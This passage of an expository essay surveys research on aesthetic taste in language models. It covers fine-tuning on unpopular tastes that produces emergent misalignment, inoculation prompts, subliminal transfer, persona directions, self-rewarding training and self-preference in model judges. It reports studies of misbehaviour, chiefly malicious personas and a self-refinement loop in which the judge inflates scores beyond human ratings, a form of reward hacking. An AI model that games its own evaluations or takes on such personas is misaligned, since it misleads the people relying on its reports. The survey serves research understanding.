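| Dish | Sushi | Escargot |
| Game | *Breath of the Wild* | *Devil May Cry 2* |
| Bed | Foam mattress | Water mattress |
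| Destination | Paris | Dubai |
| Smell | Roses | Sewage |

Only the songs clearly fall within the subjects of the training data, so the test mostly measures whether the taste spread to new areas. It is a rough measure, since Stephenie Meyer is a bestselling novelist and liking escargot is quite different from liking the smell of sewage. Random choice would also produce the unpopular option half the time. If an ordinary model nearly always picks roses and *The Godfather*, a rise in unpopular choices to 50% or less could mean that the trained model had become less discriminating. Only a rate above 50% would show that it favours what others dislike. Tan and colleagues describe the rates for inoculated models as substantially elevated.

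Their explanation is that a model learns less from data it already predicts well. If the instruction describes a malicious assistant, the model doesn't have to become more malicious in general to make the answers likely. In a simpler experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. By the same reasoning, an instruction to love unpopular art should have suppressed the taste instead of the malice.

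This counts against another commenter's suggestion that training can't change a model's aesthetic standards without also changing its moral ones, because a single objective governs both. Evidently it can, though the separation may be incomplete. When Tan and colleagues inoculated models trained on insecure code, some ordinary-looking instructions still brought out the misalignment at test time. An inoculated model with odd tastes might likewise be malicious only in certain contexts.

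The inoculation results also held for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where the misalignment was weaker to begin with. Woodruff worked on both studies and helped run the experiments on open models, so this isn't an independent check.

### A liking passed on through numbers

Training can also transmit a preference through data that doesn't mention the thing preferred. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and others, 2025), a model with a particular trait generated unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on that data acquired the trait.

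Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 examples of random numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on those examples with the instruction removed. When asked in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 25%.

It's less clear that the trained model had come to like owls. Inoculation stopped the transfer whether the added instruction was to love owls or to hate them, while an instruction to love birds in general had no effect. If the numbers had carried a liking for owls, an instruction to hate them should have been a poor description of it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had instead learned to give more weight to the word "owl". That would make the result more like the goblin habit in OpenAI's models than a preference for owls.

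Subliminal transfer depends on the two models sharing a base model. The numbers seem to encode something about one network's weights that a different network can't pick up. Woodruff contrasts this with fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, which affected both GPT-4.1 and Qwen, models from different developers. Both must have learned the connection between those tastes and misbehaviour, most likely from human writing.

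### Tastes that belong to a character

The persona account is one possible explanation of that connection. A pretrained model has learned from text by many kinds of people and can continue a text in the voice of any of them. Later training teaches it to play one character by default, the helpful assistant. On this view, a taste is one of the character's traits, and each trait is evidence about the others.

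Training on harmless answers could make a model more likely to play an offensive character. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is playing a helpful assistant rather than someone who enjoys offending people, and that the second character is ten times as likely to praise recorder solos. After three answers praising them, the odds are 99 to 1,000, so the offensive character has a probability of about 91%. Fine-tuning doesn't do this calculation, but it favours whatever change makes the training answers more likely.

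The calculation leaves out harmless eccentrics, who also like strange music. If a harmless eccentric character starts with the same odds as the offensive character and is equally likely to praise recorder solos, the offensive character's probability reaches only 48%. Since about 84% of GPT-4.1's answers were not misaligned after Woodruff's training, the model may have learned some mixture of the two. The amount of misbehaviour would depend on how often human writing pairs odd tastes with ill will.

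Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for these characters inside three open models. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The main direction of variation ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluators' end, and in two of the three models, "poet" was among the five roles least like it.

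So a character with pronounced artistic tastes is, for these models, rather unlike the one they normally play. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed within the assistant's usual range during most conversations about writing, but that requests for a specific authorial voice tended to push them out of it. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell relative to the assistant. When the researchers pushed activations strongly away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose. This may be relevant to the contemplative essays that models write when given complete freedom, if the invitation itself draws them out of their usual role.

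In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to give each task a utility, in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. They then found a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicted the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's actual preferences at 0.87.

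Adding "you adore cheese" or its opposite to a prompt shifted Gemma's choices about cheese, and the predictions shifted with them. Its preferences changed more when it played a whole character. As a mathematician, it avoided writing stories, which it liked well enough by default. When it played a sadistic villain, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's.

Even so, the formula fitted to the assistant predicted the villain's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. If the formula had captured only what the assistant likes, the correlation should have been negative. The characters therefore seem to share some internal way of marking a task as attractive, but to apply it to different tasks. That correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the formula misses much of the villain's taste. But when Gilg and colleagues raised the activations for one of two tasks along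 this direction and lowered the other's, they could largely control which task each of six prompted characters chose.

The researchers also looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath all the characters and found no clear sign of one. Predictions were biased towards whichever character they had used to fit the formula, with no special bias towards the assistant. This is evidence against the idea that a model has its own taste hidden beneath its roles, but the evidence is limited because it comes from seven characters in one model.

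### Whether such tastes are stable

The persona account makes tastes look more substantial in one respect. If a taste comes with other traits, unlike an isolated verbal habit, an observer can use it to predict other behavior, such as how a model that praises recorder solos will answer a question about power. On the functionalist view of preference, that is a reason to take the taste seriously, though it would be the character's taste and last only as long as the model kept playing that character. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models "only loosely" to the assistant.

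The account is still in dispute. Domingues and colleagues list two rival explanations of emergent misalignment, one based on the intentions implied by the training data and the other on properties of the training process. Neither set of experiments on activations used models trained on unpopular tastes. Most of the characters existed only in prompts, and fine-tuned ones may work differently. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a large Qwen model to be a sadist, the assistant's formula did not predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). The formula did carry over to a small Llama model that other researchers had trained to play eleven different characters. Measuring where Woodruff's models fall on the assistant axis before and after training would be a fairly direct test.

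Another experiment shows how much the context of later training can matter. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. When these answers came with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model began answering in German as Bob too, but when they came with "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Choice of language is hardly a matter of taste, but one character's taste might survive or disappear in the same way.

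All the training that changed tastes here was strange or harmful, which makes it a severe test of stability. Fine-tuning a model on customer-service transcripts may not change its taste in art. An experimenter could repeat the choices between names and cities from Blumer and colleagues' study before and after ordinary fine-tuning, then compare the two rankings. A correlation near 0.7 would match the stability of people's preferences over a few weeks. If the persona account is right, the correlation should fall well below that mainly when the training also changes the model's other behavior.

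## Models that judge and revise their own work

In most of the training described so far, people or a separate scorer judged quality. A language model can also judge its own drafts. When nothing outside the model determines which of two poems is better, judging its own work might help keep its writing to a standard, or it might only strengthen its existing habits.

### Choosing, revising and rewarding

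Suppose that a user asks for two lines about rain on a tin roof, and that the model always writes one of these poems:

- A: "Rain on the tin roof, soft and slow, / sings of the summers we used to know."
- B: "All night the roof keeps count of the rain / and loses its place."

Readers like A and B equally, and the model writes A 60% of the time. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of model judges, describes three points at which a model's judgment can affect what the user gets.

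The model can write four poems, compare them and return its favourite. If it picks A whenever A is available, the user sees A about 97% of the time, because the model returns B only when all four drafts are B. This happens without any change to the model's weights. The survey mentions a method of this kind, Creative Beam Search, which is meant to make results more varied and creative. It could make them less so if the judge has a strong favourite.

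The model can also write B, criticise it for ending abruptly, and revise it in response. If each revision turns B into A 30% of the time and never turns A into B, three revisions raise the share of A from 60% to 86%.

Finally, the model's scores can serve as a self-evaluated reward in training. Choosing and revising affect only the current conversation, but training changes how the model writes from then on. It also changes how the model judges writing, since the model uses the same weights for both.

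### How a leaning compounds

Suppose the judge favors text the model is already likely to write, as human raters with a typicality bias of strength α do. At the optimum, training then raises the ratio of A's probability to B's to the power 1 + α/β, as in the earlier example with city names. Ordinary training applies this exponent once. With self-evaluated rewards, developers can start the next round with the newly trained model as both judge and reference, which applies the exponent again to the larger ratio. With α/β = 0.5, a ratio of 1.5 rises to about 3.9 after three rounds and 21.7 after five. The table shows how often the model writes A under this arrangement and three others, starting from 60% in each.

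| Arrangement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and reference both updated | 65% | 71% | 80% | 96% |
| Judge fixed, reference updated | 65% | 69% | 73% | 81% |
| Judge updated, reference fixed | 65% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Judge and reference both fixed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Fixing the judge alone slows the drift without stopping it, because every round adds the same push. Fixing the reference alone does more in this example, but only because α is smaller than β. If α were at least as large as β, the share of A would keep growing towards 100%.

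Outside data can also limit the drift if there is enough of it. Suppose developers fine-tune the model after each round on a mixture of its own poems and human poems, and the human poems are 60% A and 40% B. The share of A levels off at about 67% if half the mixture is human, and at about 95% if only a tenth is.

Rewarding variety works more directly. If developers subtract γ·log π(y) from the reward, where π(y) is the poem's current probability, the exponent becomes 1 + (α − γ)/β. Setting γ equal to α keeps the ratio at 1.5, and a slightly larger γ moves it towards 1.

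The calculation assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that the judge rates A and B equal in quality. Even a small difference in quality would outweigh the leaning. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the leaning gives A an advantage of only 0.02 in the first round. If the judge also rated B 0.03 higher for quality, the ratio would shrink and B would eventually take over. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.03 means that B would win less than 51% of comparisons based on quality alone.

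*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses an even simpler judge in part of its analysis, where the reward is the log-probability of an answer under the current model. The current model is also the reference. With β = 1, this squares the ratio in every round, so the share of A would reach 96% after three rounds. That can be useful for arithmetic, because a model's most likely answer is often correct, but there is no similar reason to think that its most likely poem is its best. However, a judge that reads a poem and writes out a score isn't computing a log-probability, so finding out what real judges favour takes experiments.

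### Training on self-awarded scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of a model learning from its own judgments, using Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it to answer requests and to score answers, using examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer out of 5 three times, and the three scores were averaged. The researchers trained it to favour its best answer over its worst, then repeated the process using the new model's answers and scores.

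The results suggest that training did more than reinforce the model's existing leanings. The judge's agreement with people's rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. In comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, the final model's answers won 47.7% of the time and the previous round's won 12.5%, with the rest tied. When the researchers compared answers blind on 50 requests, each successive model also did better. But these were general requests, where one answer is often more useful than another, so the gains are weak evidence of what happens when two answers are equally good.

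The average length of the model's answers more than doubled, rising by 42% in the first round of self-scoring and by 64% in the second. A compounding habit would produce this kind of accelerating growth, but the second round also used nearly twice as many pairs of answers. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the higher ratings.

The researchers discarded any pair in which the best and worst answers had the same score, so the model learned nothing from ties. But averaging three attempts makes exact ties rarer, and two equally good poems, such as A and B, might score 4 and 4.33 by luck. Luck would favour each poem about equally often, but a slight, consistent preference for rhyme would favour the rhyming poem more often, and training would pick up that preference.

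The scoring instructions also included a stylistic preference. They gave the fourth point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", a criterion poorly suited to poems. The format of the instructions also affected the model's judgments. Before the model had any training as a judge, it agreed with people's rankings 65.1% of the time using these instructions and 26.6% of the time using a multiple-choice version of the same five-point scale.

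Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, later used self-judgement in training K2, a large commercial model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 wrote several answers to requests for creative writing and other open-ended tasks, then compared them in pairs using written criteria. The core criteria were clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Two further rules forbade answers from opening with a compliment or explaining why they were good. Human annotators wrote additional criteria for particular kinds of request.

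None of the core criteria mentions imagery, rhythm or originality. K2 could also weigh most of the criteria against what the report calls its "internal priors", so those priors could easily have decided its choice between two poems like A and B. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound certain about things that are ambiguous, because the criteria penalise hedging and reward decisive answers. A preference for a confident voice can therefore come from rules written to make answers clearer.

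Moonshot also included some protection against drift. It trained the critic on preference datasets before reinforcement learning began, kept updating it on tasks with checkable answers, and mixed hand-picked text into the training. But the penalty term compared K2 with its previous version instead of a fixed original. Moonshot argues that the checkable tasks ground the critic's more subjective judgements. These tasks could make a critic more careful, but their answers contain no information about which of two responses is better on subjective grounds.

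K2 won 85% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by another model. Users voting blind in July 2025 ranked it fifth among all models and first among open ones. Both results compare whole models, so they don't show how much self-critique contributed.

### What the criteria say about taste

Several systems published in 2026 have a model draft or apply a rubric for each writing request, and they handle taste in opposite ways. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model checks proposed criteria and treats any that rely on "beautiful prose" or "captivating style" as errors, because these qualities are too subjective to measure. The model would accept a requirement that a poem mention a tin roof. If two poems both mention one, they tie, and the choice between them depends on the reference model and the path of training.

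The critic in *UniCreative*, by contrast, writes five criteria for each request and is told to consider "aesthetic appeal" when the request is for a poem. That lets the reward distinguish A from B, but the phrase doesn't define what is appealing, so the scoring model has to supply that from its own weights.

The judge in *Writer-R1* (2026) gives each criterion a whole-number score, using written descriptions of what each range of scores means. Such descriptions could make scores more consistent across poems, but they would settle the choice between A and B only if a person or model had already written a preference for rhyme or plainness into them.

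### Whether models favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own outputs above comparable ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which, and saw each pair in both orders.

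The definition requires texts of equal quality, but the pairwise test had no human ratings to establish that, so the researchers compared the judges with each other instead. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 0.7 against Llama's, a Llama judge that applies the same standard to the same pairs should give its own summaries 0.3. For every pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1, so at least one judge in each pair must have rated its own work more favourably than the other judge rated it.

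Position bias makes the size of the effect uncertain. Swapping the order of the two summaries made GPT-4 reverse its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 89%. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias towards one position, but there is little preference left to measure when a model reverses its choice as often as Llama did.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama to recognise their own work, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks followed the same trend, but some were bound to, because a model trained always to answer "1" will score 50% on both measures once results are averaged over both orders of presenting the texts. The researchers accept that the correlation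 doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

A model can favour its own work without recognising it, and this self-preference may not be an error. A poet who likes plain endings will write poems with plain endings and then like them. A model that writes and judges by the same taste should likewise favour its own work. When the objective doesn't determine a choice, we would expect some self-preference from a model with a stable taste that guides both its writing and its judging.

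*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates favouritism from good judgement by using answers whose quality can be checked objectively. Much of capable models' preference for their own answers was legitimate, because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained, especially on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer bad answers but favoured the ones they gave more strongly. The problem was smaller when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict. This method can't separate favouritism from good judgement for poems A and B, since neither is objectively worse.

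Labels can also affect a model's judgments. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured whichever summary the researchers labelled as the judge's own, even when the label was false. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models to judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, alongside versions by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, true labels or false ones. Both the people and the models favoured work labelled as human. If a label can push a model towards its own work in one task and towards human work in another, a preference for its own writing can't fully explain its judgments.

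### Five rounds of revision

Scores can also drift when the weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted first as the judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and then as the author, rewriting it. Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each version using the same criteria, and no one saw two versions of the same essay.

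With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The two agreed clearly only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving by both measures. Human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first revision or eventually fell. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human scores for its later revisions were still rising.

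The judge's inflated scores seem to have come mostly from the conversation, perhaps because a judge that has just asked for a change gives credit when the change is made. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that the essay's author and its judge share blind spots because they are the same model. But in one of their controls, a fresh copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A blind spot in the weights should have affected that copy too.

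That explanation isn't complete either. The gap was large when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other, even when the judge saw more. With only 23 essays in each arrangement, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. It also never used different models to write and judge, so it can't show whether using one model for both roles matters. Both models are now old, and the milder result with GPT-4 suggests that newer ones might do better.

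Anyone using a model to revise poetry could at least use the same control, which is to have a fresh copy of the model rate the drafts without seeing the conversation. If the model rates its fifth draft 9 out of 10 and the fresh copy rates it 6, much of the apparent improvement comes from the conversation.

### Praise for nonsense

A fresh judge can still have peculiar tastes. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality (AFP, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, The Star, 2026). The plainest text was "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Heilig made it stranger and stranger by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were nearly meaningless, with phrases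 such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, including when they reasoned before answering. Earlier work had suggested a similar tendency. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models rate mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound statements.

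The starting text is deliberately flat, which weakens the result, because some human readers might also rate a baffling sentence as more literary than a dull one. The AFP report doesn't include human ratings of the same texts or the number of trials, and the work had not been peer reviewed. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different from the models. Adding a well-written version of the same scene would help, because if the models rated the nonsense above that too, dullness couldn't explain the preference.

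Heilig noticed that GPT began to describe some of his phrases as a literary experiment after he published a similar test in August 2025. He suspects that OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the old phrases would be a poor test of whether its underlying taste had changed.

If the preference is real, it contradicts the assumption behind the calculation with poems A and B. A language model should find "It was raining" far more likely than the phrase about the eschaton, so a judge that favoured likely text would have chosen the plain version. These judges seem to respond to signs of literary ambition, such as rare words and dense imagery. Training a model on their scores could move it towards a style it rarely uses rather than reinforce its usual one, though a penalty tied to a fixed reference would resist that shift. Heilig warns that such effects could pass from one model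 to the next as companies use models to judge other models' work.

### A loop with no judge

Convergence doesn't require a judge. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) describes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a short prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and Stable Diffusion drew a new one from the description. One prompt was about a person alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), the researchers were Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau.

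The paper's abstract reports 700 runs, each with 100 cycles of generating and describing images, at seven levels of randomness. The runs ended in just 12 main motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* adds that the result held for four image generators, four captioning models and longer prompts. Hintze attributes much of this convergence to the training data, which reflects what people tend to photograph.

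Nothing in this loop scored or selected a picture. A caption leaves things out, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with the rest. Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of losing the forgotten language and almost no chance of bringing it back. About half the runs would then have lost it after 14 cycles, and more than 99% after 100. A lighthouse survives because the captioning model names it and the generator can draw one.

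In runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the pictures settled on a generic motif after about 100 cycles and sometimes switched abruptly to another several hundred cycles later. So a system can produce the same kind of picture hundreds of times without any part of it ranking that picture above another.

Adding a judge could make the convergence faster or prevent it. Suppose the generator draws four pictures in each cycle and a judge keeps one. If the judge keeps the most conventional picture, the forgotten language disappears whenever any of the four has lost it, and half the runs lose it within four cycles. If the judge keeps the picture closest to the original prompt, the language disappears only when all four have lost it, which would happen in fewer than one run in a thousand over 100 cycles if the losses are independent. When Maerten and colleagues used the image scorer HPSv3 to choose among rewritten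 prompts, the pictures became generic within five rounds, so HPSv3 seems to have acted more like the first judge.

### A standard or a second leaning

A model has a standard for its own work only if it can rate its usual output as a failure. It can do so when there is something to check, such as punctuation, a sum or the subject of the original prompt, or when people have written the standard down. K2, for example, could penalize its own habit of opening with a compliment because Moonshot had written a rule against it.

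When two poems both satisfy every written criterion, the judge can choose between them only by the preferences in its own weights. These may or may not match the way the model writes. If they match, training on the judge's choices strengthens the model's habit, as in the calculation for A and B. If they don't, as Heilig's results suggest for literary prose, training moves the writing towards what the judge prefers. In both cases, the model's writing and judgements should agree more closely afterwards, so self-rewarding training could make an aesthetic preference more stable without improving it.

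As with reward models, retraining with new random seeds would help show where such a preference comes from. Several copies of one model could each be trained on their own verdicts about equally good poems. If all the copies settled on A, the cause would more likely be a leaning the original model already had, as a writer or as a judge.
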